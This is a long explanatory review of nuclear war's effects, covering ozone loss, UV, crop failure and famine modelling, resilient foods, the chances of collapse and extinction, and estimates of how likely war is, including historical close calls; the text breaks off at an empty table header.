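Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs about 90 per cent of the sun's ultraviolet-B, the light mainly responsible for sunburn. Hot soot speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone, and smoke blocks some of the light that produces it. Bardeen and colleagues included both effects in *Extreme Ozone Loss Following Nuclear War Results in Enhanced Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2021). They found that 150 Tg of soot would destroy 75 per cent of the world's ozone at the worst point and that the loss would last 15 years. Studies in the 1980s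 predicted less damage because they included nitrogen oxides from the fireballs but not smoke.

Estimates of ozone loss from 5 Tg of soot vary more. Mills's group found a loss of 20 to 25 per cent and Bardeen's about 25 per cent, with recovery after roughly 12 years. In *Nuclear War In a World Brimming With Plastic*, Yook and Solomon (2025) added organic smoke and the chlorine and bromine that burning plastics and other urban materials release. This raised the simulated loss to about 40 per cent worldwide and more than 80 per cent over the Arctic.

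However, Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, found an ozone loss of only about 12 per cent from 5 Tg of soot alone in a newer version of WACCM. They also found that 16 Tg from a war between the United States and Russia would destroy about as much ozone as 5 Tg from a war between India and Pakistan, so the location of the fires can matter as much as the amount of soot.

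The amount of ultraviolet light at the ground depends on the smoke as well as the ozone. With 150 Tg of soot, ultraviolet-B first drops by about 90 per cent because the smoke blocks it. Once enough soot has fallen out, the damaged ozone layer lets through more than normal, about 40 per cent more by the eighth or ninth year. The ultraviolet index in the tropics then exceeds 35, and the World Health Organization classes anything above 11 as extreme. With 5 Tg, the smoke blocks little ultraviolet light, so the increase comes early and peaks in the second year.

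Xu, Xia and colleagues used these simulations to estimate skin cancer deaths in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026). They assumed that each 1 per cent increase in ultraviolet exposure raises cancer rates by a fixed percentage, then adjusted for age and skin colour. Over a century, 5 Tg would cause about 21,000 extra deaths using Bardeen's simulation and 75,000 using Yook's. For comparison, skin cancer killed about 72,000 people in 2000 alone.

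The calculation for 150 Tg gives about 15,800 fewer deaths over the century, because the dark early years outweigh the bright later ones. This is not a realistic forecast, because it assumes that nobody dies in the war or the famine and that people spend as much time outdoors as before.

The higher estimate for 5 Tg also warrants caution. Ultraviolet-B peaks at about the same level in both simulations, and the increase is larger in Yook's (55 per cent) than in Bardeen's (about 20 per cent) mainly because Yook's model has less ultraviolet light in normal conditions. Under either estimate, skin cancer would add very little to the toll from hunger. Ultraviolet light could do more harm by damaging crops, though Jehn's review suggests this would matter only in the most severe wars.

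### From weather to calories

A crop model follows a plant from sowing to harvest and uses the temperature, rain and sunlight from a climate model to calculate its growth. Cold slows the plant's development and dim light reduces photosynthesis. Xia and colleagues did this for maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat on the world's existing farmland. They then combined the losses in each country according to the calories each crop provides:

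loss of crop calories = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃ + w₄R₄

Here R is the share of a crop that the country loses, and w is that crop's share of the calories from all four. For example, if a country gets 60 per cent of these calories from wheat and 40 per cent from rice, and loses half the wheat and a fifth of the rice, it loses 38 per cent of the calories. Xia's group applied the resulting percentage loss to all other crops, such as potatoes and fruit. They reduced meat and milk in line with the loss of grass and feed, and used a separate model for ocean fish.

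In simulations, crop calories fell by 7 per cent on average over the first five years with 5 Tg of soot, by up to 50 per cent with 47 Tg, and by about 90 per cent in the worst years with 150 Tg. Even the 7 per cent loss would be larger than any since UN records began in 1961. Catches of wild ocean fish would fall less than harvests, but they could not make up for the lost crops because they provide only about 0.5 per cent of the world's calories.

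Two newer studies used different crop models and found losses of similar size. Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses*, simulated six major crops and found that calories would fall by 23 per cent with 16 Tg, 53 per cent with 47 Tg and 85 per cent with 150 Tg. Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, modelled maize, including damage from ultraviolet light, and found losses of 7 per cent with 5 Tg and 80 per cent with 150 Tg. This agreement makes large crop losses more credible, if the assumed cold and darkness are right.

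Until 2026 nobody had grown crops in the conditions these models describe. For *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) grew wheat, canola and potatoes indoors under the light and temperatures of an extreme nuclear winter. In the tropical chamber, at 18 to 20 °C, all three produced useful yields, and wheat reached about 60 per cent of today's global average. In the temperate chamber, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The researchers could still gather grain by hand, but a combine harvester would miss much of it.

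Crop models do not include this problem, so they may overestimate the wheat that temperate countries could harvest. The experiment was small, with only three pots for each of the two tropical wheat treatments and a single pot each for tropical canola and potatoes. But other evidence also suggests that crop models underestimate losses. *Global gridded crop models underestimate yield losses from climatic extremes* (Auer, Maeyer and colleagues, 2026) found that they understate the damage from heat and drought, which farmers already experience. The models may be no better at estimating damage from extreme cold.

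### Six wars and their famines

Xia and colleagues compared six amounts of soot. Five would come from wars between India and Pakistan, and the sixth from a war involving the United States, its allies, Russia and China.

| Soot | Warheads on urban targets | Yield of each | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 | 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million |
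| 27 Tg | 250 | 50 kt | 97 million | 1,426 million |
| 37 Tg | 250 | 100 kt | 127 million | 2,081 million |
| 47 Tg | 500 | 100 kt | 164 million | 2,512 million |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 100 kt | 360 million | 5,341 million |

*Estimates from Xia and colleagues, who used food data for 2010 and a world population of 6.7 billion.*

Some of these wars would need more warheads than the countries have ready. India and Pakistan own about 360 between them, fewer than the 500 assumed here, and the 4,400 warheads in the last case exceed the number now deployed worldwide. These cases also assume that every warhead hits an urban target, which the National Academies' scenarios do not. The table therefore shows the effects of each amount of soot, but not that a war of that size would produce that much.

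The last column shows the number of people who would starve if each country shared its food so that as many people as possible received 1,911 kilocalories a day and the rest received nothing. These deaths cannot simply be added to the direct deaths, because people killed by the explosions are still included among those who need food.

Xia's group assumed that the war begins in mid-May, that people finish all stored food in the first year and that international food trade stops completely. In their scenario, farmers keep planting the same crops in the same places, and nobody develops new sources of food. For the figures in the table, they also assumed that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals and that livestock get the rest.

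The researchers also modelled two other responses, in which farmers either keep raising livestock as usual or stop after the first year. With 150 Tg, the choice makes little difference because hardly any grain is left to divert, and the world's food supply falls by 77 to 81 per cent in all three cases. Eating everything that households now waste would reduce the number of people without food only from 5.3 to 5.1 billion.

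The losses differ widely between countries. With 37 Tg of soot from a war between India and Pakistan, the food available in the second year falls by 88 per cent in Russia, 75 per cent in China and 60 per cent in the United States, but by only 5 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Pakistan. These figures include the effects of soot and the end of trade, but not the destruction in the countries at war. Northern countries lose the most because their growing seasons are already short. Even with 150 Tg, Australia could feed its people, because it grows a lot of wheat and the cooling there does the crop little harm.

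The crop model could underestimate losses because it leaves out killing frosts, assumes that farmers always have enough water for irrigation, and treats winter wheat as spring wheat. For 5 Tg of soot, it also gives smaller losses than the average of six other crop models. The study uses a single climate model and runs one simulation for each amount of soot above 5 Tg. Random variation in the weather is unlikely to change the results for these larger amounts much, but an error shared by all the simulations could.

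### How much of the toll comes from the end of trade

Stopping trade would cause hunger even if harvests were normal. According to Xia's group, countries that relied only on their own food could support 94.8 per cent of the world's people, leaving about 350 million short. That is more than the 255 million without food in the 5 Tg case, where people eat half of the animal feed. In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) similarly found that, with normal harvests and no trade, countries could meet only 94 per cent of the world's food needs even after rationing food and diverting feed to people. Much of the toll at 5 Tg therefore probably comes from the assumed end of trade.

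With 5 Tg of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if people shared it evenly across the world, with no change to livestock. With 27 Tg, everyone could survive if people also stopped wasting food at home. With 47 Tg, there would be enough if people also ate all the crops now fed to animals. Up to 47 Tg, the headline figure of more than 2 billion deaths depends on countries failing to share food. With 150 Tg, ordinary farming could not feed the world however people shared the food.

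But sharing on that scale seems unlikely. Governments restricted food exports in 2007–08, 2020 and 2022, after far smaller shocks. Even without bans, trade would shrink because exporters would have less to sell. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) modelled the network of food trade and found that many countries would lose 50 to 100 per cent of their food imports after a sharp loss of sunlight. Xia's assumption of no trade is therefore pessimistic for a small war but much closer to what might happen after a very large one.

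### What could feed people in a nuclear winter

Most research on preventing such a famine comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), an organisation that studies food supplies after global catastrophes. Rivers and colleagues, most of whom work at ALLFED, calculated what share of people different measures could feed after a 150 Tg war. They counted people as fed if they could receive 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month, assuming the rest received nothing.

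| Measures | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Less waste; feed and biofuel crops go to people | 29% | 52% |
| Also rationing, with people always fed before animals | 51% | 69% |
| Also resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

*Estimates from Rivers and colleagues for 150 Tg of soot. Each row includes the measures above it. A dash means that the table gives no figure.*

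Rationing helps because it saves food from the first months for the coldest years. In the simpler cases, people don't start eating biofuel crops until six months after the war, or animal feed until a year after. Rivers and colleagues think governments would need laws ready in advance to move faster.

Resilient foods are those that people could still produce with little sunlight or in much colder weather. The study includes hardier crops, seaweed, cheap plastic-covered greenhouses, sugar made from plant fibre in converted paper mills, and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas. The factory-made foods would help northern countries most, because their fields would freeze, while the crops, greenhouses and seaweed would do more for the tropics. Some would come too late for countries with little stored food, such as Nigeria, which could run short within six months.

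Blouin and colleagues (2025) found that moving crops, one of the more conventional measures, could roughly double food production in the worst years after a war that produced 150 Tg of soot, from about 15 to 30 per cent of normal. Farmers would grow much more rapeseed and other cold-tolerant crops. After a smaller war, they would do better to expand rice and maize, which produce many calories where the weather stays warm enough. The growth-chamber experiment supports growing hardy crops in the tropics, but gives less reason to rely on wheat further north.

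Rivers and colleagues acknowledge that their result of 109 per cent is a best case. Their plan requires 190 million hectares of greenhouses and, for seaweed alone, about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, roughly 300 times the amount factories produced in 2016. They estimate that preparing and testing the new foods before a war would cost between $30 million and $300 million. That is cheap if the plan works, but nobody has tried anything similar at this scale. The savings from rationing, animal feed and moving crops are more believable because they need far less new industry.

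### Fuel, fertiliser and order

Xia's and Rivers's groups leave out losses that could make the famine worse. Farmers need fuel to run tractors and transport food, and fertiliser and pesticides to keep yields high. Jehn's review cites an estimate that shortages of these supplies could reduce food production by up to 70 per cent, with some of that loss adding to the damage from cold. Countries that still had good harvests would be vulnerable too, especially islands that import their fuel.

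Jehn describes a 2026 study by Lamilla Cuellar and colleagues, who found that the ground would freeze deeply enough to disrupt drinking water supplies across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Sea ice could also close important ports, making it harder to move food even if governments wanted to trade.

Rivers and colleagues treat their figures as upper limits on survival partly because they don't model hoarding, riots, mass migration or continued fighting. Rationing works only if a government can collect food, protect it and persuade people that they will get their share. Factories can make new foods only if they have power, workers and parts. The 150 Tg case assumes attacks on seven countries, including the United States, China, Japan and Germany, which have much of the industry needed to make these foods.

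## Whether nuclear war could end civilisation or humanity

A nuclear war could kill billions of people and still leave working governments and industries in much of the world. Civilisation could also collapse everywhere without humans dying out, and different evidence is relevant to each of these outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass death | A large share of humanity dies, but many states and industries keep working | Estimates of blast, fallout and famine |
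| Collapse | States and industry fail almost everywhere | Past wars, blackouts and disasters; how much countries depend on each other |
| Collapse without recovery | Survivors never rebuild an industrial civilisation | The knowledge and resources left; how often other disasters strike |
| Extinction | Nobody survives | The number of survivors, where they live and what they could eat |

Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction, counts civilisation as collapsed only if nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government produce little or nothing for more than six months. By that definition, the ruin of the United States and Russia would not count as a collapse if Brazil and Australia kept their power stations running.

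### How societies could break down

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth could black out much of a continent without directly killing anyone. It produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that reaches everything within sight of the explosion. From 400 km up, the pulse reaches about 2,200 km in every direction, although its effects weaken with distance. The first part of the pulse is very fast and damages electronics, then a slower part drives strong currents through long power lines, much as a solar storm does. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues report in *No Place to Hide* (2026) that several states have protected some of their equipment but none has done so on a large scale.

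A long blackout would soon stop water and fuel pumps, and hospitals would lose the refrigeration that keeps insulin, vaccines and blood usable. Engineers need working communications to restart a power grid, and communications need power. Because industries depend on each other in this way, moderate damage can cause a much larger loss of output. Jehn and colleagues give the example of Japan in the Second World War, which lost around 30 per cent of its industrial capacity while production fell by around 80 per cent. A naval blockade had also cut off Japan's raw materials, so the bombing doesn't explain the whole drop.

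The Cold War study on Atomic Archive compares recovery from an all-out attack on the United States to a race to restore production before stocks run out and tools wear out. At first the survivors would have enough of most goods, because far fewer people would be left to use them. Medicines would be the main exception, since they expire quickly and their factories are in cities. If production did not recover in time, people would have less to live on and would produce still less, until the country perhaps reached "the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages".

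According to the study, organisation would probably be a harder problem than equipment. People are reluctant to go to work if looters might empty their homes, and they want to be paid in something that others will accept. Barter is inefficient, and ration cards need a stronger government than the war would probably leave. Owners might hide their stocks so that officials couldn't seize them. The country could even split into regions that fought each other. This is plausible, but the reasoning covers only one country and assumes no significant ecological damage.

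Countries that were not hit would still lose suppliers, customers and credit. Much smaller shocks have spread widely. Thailand's currency devaluation in 1997 set off a crisis that disrupted economies across East Asia and reached Latin America and Europe. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted almost a third of the world's wheat market. A large nuclear war would interrupt trade in food, fuel, fertiliser, medicines and machine parts at the same time. The National Academies point out that trade links also let undamaged countries send help, but this works less well if every country is short of the same things.

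Past disasters give some reason for hope. Sociologists have found that people mostly cooperate after earthquakes and hurricanes, and that looting is rare. In Wiblin and Harris's *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (2021), Rodriguez said that trains were running in Hiroshima on about the second day, and that a bank that had lost its staff reopened within days. But the rest of Japan could send workers and supplies to Hiroshima. After a war that had ruined many countries, survivors might have no reason to expect help.

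Nobody has a sound method for calculating the chance that a nuclear war would cause society to collapse. The National Academies conclude that researchers lack the data and models to link a particular war to its social effects, and cannot yet identify the point at which combined failures would cause a collapse.

### Why some people would probably survive

The explosions themselves could not kill everyone. An 800 kt warhead would kill nearly everyone within about 2.5 km, an area of 20 km². *Nuclear weapons*, an assessment by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calculates that covering the world's urban land would take about 175,000 such warheads, and almost half of humanity lives elsewhere. The world has about a fourteenth as many warheads, and most of them are less powerful.

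Fallout would reach further. Rodriguez starts from a 1983 estimate that a 10,000 Mt war would spread lethal fallout over about 30 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere. She puts the US and Russian arsenals at about a quarter of that yield, which suggests lethal fallout over up to 7.5 per cent of the hemisphere. This is a rough estimate, because fallout depends on how many warheads explode near the ground. A great many people could live in the affected area, but much of the Southern Hemisphere would probably receive no lethal fallout.

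Famine is the more serious threat to the species. But even in the largest famine that Xia's group modelled, there was enough food for more than a billion people, though the model left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser. Luke Oman, who worked on the 2007 simulation of a war producing 150 Tg of soot, put the chance that such a war would leave nobody alive at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

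Rodriguez asked what would happen to the survivors of three catastrophes. The middle one is somewhat deadlier than Xia's worst case.

| Killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
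| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, after a war that also involved biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Her threshold is low because even a very small group could repopulate the Earth. The world's 10 million or so Ashkenazi Jews, for example, descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. She puts the minimum viable population, the smallest with enough genetic variety to repopulate the Earth, at 100 to 1,000. A smaller group would suffer more inherited disease but would not necessarily die out.

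Leftover food and goods would give survivors time to learn to farm or fish, but how much time is unclear. Rodriguez wrote in her analysis that if half of humanity died, supplies would last the rest several months to a year, but in the later interview she said that grain would last only a week or two. The difference greatly affects how many people would starve, but it matters less for extinction because a few hundred thousand survivors would have more food than they could eat before it spoiled.

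Rodriguez also uses a simple calculation to show how hard it would be to kill everyone. If n groups of survivors each have a chance q of dying out, and what happens to one group does not affect the others, then:

chance of extinction = qⁿ

If 800,000 people live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that every group dies out is only about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 10,000 with the same 99 per cent chance each, it rises to 45 per cent. Rodriguez considers 99 per cent too pessimistic for groups that large. At 90 per cent, the chance that all 80 die out falls to about 1 in 5,000.

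The weak point is the assumption that each group survives or dies independently of the others. An unexpectedly long winter or a disease that travellers carried between settlements could kill them all. A 1 per cent chance of such a disaster would raise the chance of extinction in the first example from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 100. Rodriguez acknowledges this problem and calls her work a first step. She spent only about an hour on some parts of it, including whether small, scattered groups would find each other.

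### Refuges in the Southern Hemisphere

A country that kept its industry could help the others rebuild. Australia and New Zealand are the usual candidates, because they are far from the likely battlefields and the surrounding ocean would limit the cooling. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, Boyd and Wilson tested whether island nations could still feed themselves. They reduced the food production of 38 island nations by the losses that Xia's group had calculated, and checked whether at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day remained. With 150 Tg of soot, five countries still had enough: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. In an early version of the results, Australia could feed another 85 million people with its surplus.

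Any errors in Xia's model would also affect these results. For New Zealand, *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* cites estimates of yield losses from 8 to 61 per cent. It also reports that grain might not fully ripen in the far south if temperatures fell by 3 °C.

Having enough food would not keep an industrial society running. New Zealand imports all its refined fuel and has closed its only oil refinery. Its food travels almost entirely by road, and Boyd and Wilson found that only 1.2 per cent of its vehicles were electric. The country also depends on imports for tyres, lubricants and many spare parts, and it often flies in foreign experts to repair essential machines.

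The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that it was "hard to see why" New Zealand would not keep most of its technology and institutions after a nuclear war. Boyd and Wilson disagree. They think that without trade the country could regress to an 18th-century farming society. They make a good case that New Zealand is a less reliable base for rebuilding than Ord supposed, but give much less reason to doubt that people there would survive, since people in the 18th century farmed without diesel.

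Australia has a large surplus of energy as well as food. But its alliance with the United States could draw an attack, particularly on the intelligence station at Pine Gap. Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents and judged Australia the country most likely to withstand a wide range of catastrophes, provided it could still trade. Their comparison relies on how often the documents name each country and on the reviewers' inferences. Boyd was also one of the reviewers, so the review adds only a little independent support.

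### Whether survivors would rebuild

Survivors would have advantages that the first farmers lacked. Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. Other survivors could learn from the books and machines that remained, and people would know that vaccines and electric motors are possible. She also argues that the most useful knowledge tends to be the most widespread. For example, far more people know that germs cause disease than can perform brain surgery. Her best guess is that regaining today's technology would take a couple of thousand years at most.

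Population could recover sooner. At 2.2 per cent a year, the peak rate of the 1960s, humanity would make up a 90 per cent loss in about a century. Rodriguez also gives an estimate of 240 years, based on growth in earlier farming societies. That requires growth of nearly 1 per cent a year, far faster than the world's population grew over most of its farming history. At 0.1 per cent a year, recovery would take 2,300 years, although plentiful empty land might speed it up.

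Several things could prevent or delay recovery. Fighting might continue, because states could still have many unused warheads and survivors would compete for food and land. Rodriguez expects most violence to end once there are enough supplies for everyone left. She is less confident about a world with nearly all survivors gathered in one region, where a single attack or natural disaster could reach them all.

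Disease would also be a danger, especially among hungry people in crowded camps. After an earthquake damaged Haiti's water and sanitation systems in 2010, cholera killed more than 10,000 people. An outbreak like that could destroy a settlement but would be unlikely to reach every continent once long-distance travel had stopped. An engineered pathogen released during the war could do far more harm.

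Resources might also be harder to get. The first industrial countries used coal and ores close to the surface, and miners have since removed much of the most accessible supply. Survivors could salvage metal from ruined cities but could not recover fuel already burned. A small population would need much less of both, so scarcity seems more likely to slow a recovery than to prevent it.

The longer rebuilding takes, the more natural disasters the survivors would face. Boyd and Wilson report that volcanic eruptions large enough to cause serious cooling probably occur every 680 to 2,100 years. Over a recovery of 2,000 years, the chance of at least one would be about 60 to 95 per cent. Humans have lived through many such eruptions, and Rodriguez argues that a species that has lasted between 100,000 and a million years cannot face a high natural risk of extinction. That is a fair argument, but a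 low risk could still matter over a long recovery. If natural disasters wiped out a species like ours once every 100,000 to a million years, the chance over 2,000 years would be between 0.2 and 2 per cent. Even the lower figure is 20 times Oman's highest estimate for direct extinction from a 150 Tg war.

Civilisation might also recover in a worse form. 80,000 Hours considers a future in which war destroys the NATO countries, leaves authoritarian states dominant, and later technology such as advanced AI makes their rule permanent. It thinks this outcome is unlikely and that the direction of any change in values is very hard to predict. The memory of the war could also make people more careful with dangerous technology.

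*A case against focusing on tail-end nuclear war risks* (2022) argues that even one nuclear attack could start a decline, by weakening the norm against using these weapons and making governments less willing to cooperate against other threats. It also argues that nobody can say how likely this is. If that is right, it undermines confident claims that the risk is either small or large.

### Estimates of existential risk

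| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | Nobody left alive, given a war that produces 150 Tg of soot | – | 0.001–0.01% |
| 80,000 Hours | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 0.01% |
| Superforecasters (median) | Fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | 0.07% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | By 2120 | 0.1% |
| Experts (median) | Fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | 0.55% |
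| David Denkenberger | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% |

*Figures from 80,000 Hours, which worked out the last one from Denkenberger's estimate of 0.3 per cent a year.*

Ord's figure is a personal judgement. The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, with results published in 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. They included specialists in particular dangers and superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. They hoped that discussion would bring the groups to agree, but it did not, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

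The median expert gave a chance of near-extinction from nuclear war about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did. The gap is less than threefold, at 0.08 per cent for experts and 0.03 per cent for superforecasters, if one instead uses the geometric mean of the odds (the nth root of the product of n forecasters' odds). Very low answers lower this mean more than the median, so some of the experts must have thought the risk tiny. For example, if three people answer 1 per cent, 1 per cent and 0.001 per cent, the median is 1 per cent but the geometric mean is about 0.1 per cent.

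The disagreement also extends beyond nuclear weapons. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent.

The estimates in the table also differ because they measure different things. If ten million farmers survived but never rebuilt an industrial civilisation, that would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition but not by the tournament's. This may explain the very high figure of 20 per cent from Denkenberger, who directs ALLFED. According to Rodriguez, he does not expect humanity to fall below the minimum viable population even in fairly extreme scenarios, so his figure probably reflects a fear that civilisation would not recover.

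Oman's estimate assumes that the war has already happened, while the others also account for how likely it is. 80,000 Hours thinks there is about a 1 in 10 chance that a nuclear war will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Combined with its 1 in 10,000 figure for existential catastrophe, this implies that only about one such war in a thousand would permanently destroy humanity's prospects. 80,000 Hours gives the tournament more weight than any other source, but sides with the participants who doubted that a nuclear winter would be severe. Someone who accepted Toon's soot estimates could reasonably put the risk higher.

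These numbers are all estimates, because no large nuclear war has happened and there is no record from which to calculate how often one ends civilisation. The National Academies warn that uncertainty builds up at every step, from the choice of targets to the effects on society. Vasco Grilo's 2024 estimate of extinction risk, about 6 in a trillion per year, is 500 million times lower than Denkenberger's yearly figure for existential catastrophe. Some of that gap exists because the two estimates are for different outcomes, but it also shows how little the evidence constrains forecasts.

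The forecasters' other predictions do not settle which group is right. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate on those questions, it might not be better at forecasting extinction, which nobody would survive to confirm.

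## How likely nuclear war is

Most published estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war fall between about 0.05 and 2 per cent. They differ partly because some researchers count a single weapon that kills a thousand people, while others count only a war that kills ten million or more, and partly because researchers disagree about how a war would start and what they can conclude from eighty years without one.

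### Routes to war

Leaders could start a nuclear war on purpose or by mistake, and a weapon could also go off without their orders. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, call an attack deliberate if leaders know what is happening and choose to strike, and inadvertent if they wrongly believe that enemy missiles are on the way and fire in response. In an accidental or unauthorised launch, safeguards fail and leaders give no order.

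*Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn 2026) lists several reasons why a leader might order a deliberate nuclear attack on an opponent who can retaliate, even though doing so seems irrational. The leader might expect an attack and want to fire first, fear losing weapons that the opponent could destroy, or see no other way to save the regime. A leader might also hope that one limited strike would frighten the opponent into stopping.

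These motives are strongest during a war or a crisis, so a deliberate strike would probably grow out of conventional fighting. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites a report by the journalist Bob Woodward that in autumn 2022 US intelligence agencies saw a 50 per cent chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The Russians withdrew before they were encircled, so nobody knows whether the estimate was right. In 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones, but neither used a nuclear weapon.

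False alarms are dangerous because leaders have so little time to check them. They might have up to half an hour if the missiles seem to come from another continent, and almost none if they seem to come from a submarine near the coast. Bad weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip and a training tape loaded at the wrong time have all set off warnings. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could make this worse by flooding leaders with information and speeding up escalation.

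Accidents have come close to setting off a nuclear weapon. In 1961 two nuclear bombs fell from an aircraft over North Carolina, and 80,000 Hours reports that five of the six safety devices on one of them failed. If it had exploded, the result would have been a disaster but might not have led to war, since the US government would probably have realized that the bomb was its own.

### Two close calls

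On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US warships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the usual version of the story, which 80,000 Hours repeats, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, had lost radio contact, thought war might already have begun and wanted to fire the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, happened to be on board and refused to authorise the launch.

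Historians have good evidence for the charges, the torpedo and the submarine's surfacing, but much weaker evidence for Savitsky's order. It comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on board, who told the story publicly about forty years later. In Orlov's account, Savitsky lost his temper and then calmed down after talking with Arkhipov and another officer. Other former Soviet submariners doubt that he came close to firing. Even if he had fired, the torpedo would have destroyed ships at sea, and President John F. Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond. Kennedy guessed that the crisis as a whole had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war.

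The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported five missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false and told his superiors so. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames. Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system.

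The dispute is about what would have happened if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack. He had no power to launch anything, and his superiors could have waited for ground radar, which would have found no missiles. Barrett and colleagues class the alarm as one that never reached the stage at which leaders decide whether to fire. But the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and its relations with the United States were very bad. A tense leadership might have accepted weaker evidence than usual. Petrov's judgement removed one danger, but the claim that he alone prevented a war is too strong.

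### What eighty quiet years imply

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the 18th century, turns such a record into a probability. It assumes that every year has the same unknown chance p of nuclear war, and that all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally plausible before considering the record.

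A given value of p produces n quiet years in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so that is how much weight it deserves once those years have passed. The weights add up to 1/(n + 1). Multiplying each value of p by its weight and adding the results gives 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)]. Dividing the second sum by the first gives the average:

chance of war next year = 1/(n + 2)

For the 80 full years from 1946 to 2025, this is 1/82, or about 1.2 per cent.

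The estimate depends on choices that the historical record cannot settle. Counting 1945 as a year with a nuclear war doubles it to 2.4 per cent. The Carnegie Endowment doubts that 1945 is much of a guide to today's risk, partly because Japan did not know that nuclear weapons existed, so the threat of them could not make it surrender. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high values of p, halves the original estimate to 0.6 per cent.

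A more serious flaw is that the rule gives the same probability, 1.2 per cent, for a nuclear war that kills a thousand people as for one that kills a billion, since neither has happened. The larger war must be less likely, but the rule cannot be used to estimate how much less.

The 80 years without a nuclear war help more to rule out a high yearly risk than to distinguish between low ones. If the risk had been above 3.7 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been less than 5 per cent. That chance would have been 45 per cent with a yearly risk of 1 per cent and 92 per cent with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, so the record favours the lower figure by only about two to one.

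### Estimating the chance of a war by mistake

Engineers who study nuclear power stations often use a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a disaster and works back through the failures that could cause it. Where several things must all go wrong, their probabilities multiply. Where any one of several events could start the trouble, their rates add up. Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree for an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. In simplified form:

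yearly rate of war = x₁q₁ + x₂q₂ + x₃q₃

For each of three kinds of false warning, x is how often it occurs and q is the chance that it passes every check and ends in a launch. The three kinds are an alarm that a second type of sensor seems to confirm, an alarm that operators cannot explain in time during a crisis, and a terrorist nuclear attack that looks like the work of the other country. If the three kinds together lead to war at a rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one such war in a year is 1 − e^(−λ).

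The researchers took the frequency of alarms from US data for 1977 to 1983 and assumed that Russia's system works in much the same way. They set the yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis at up to 6 per cent, with 2 per cent the most likely value, and assumed that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. During a crisis, one type of sensor would be enough to convince commanders. Because most of these inputs are uncertain, they ran the calculation 10,000 times with different values.

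| Assumption | Median yearly chance | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
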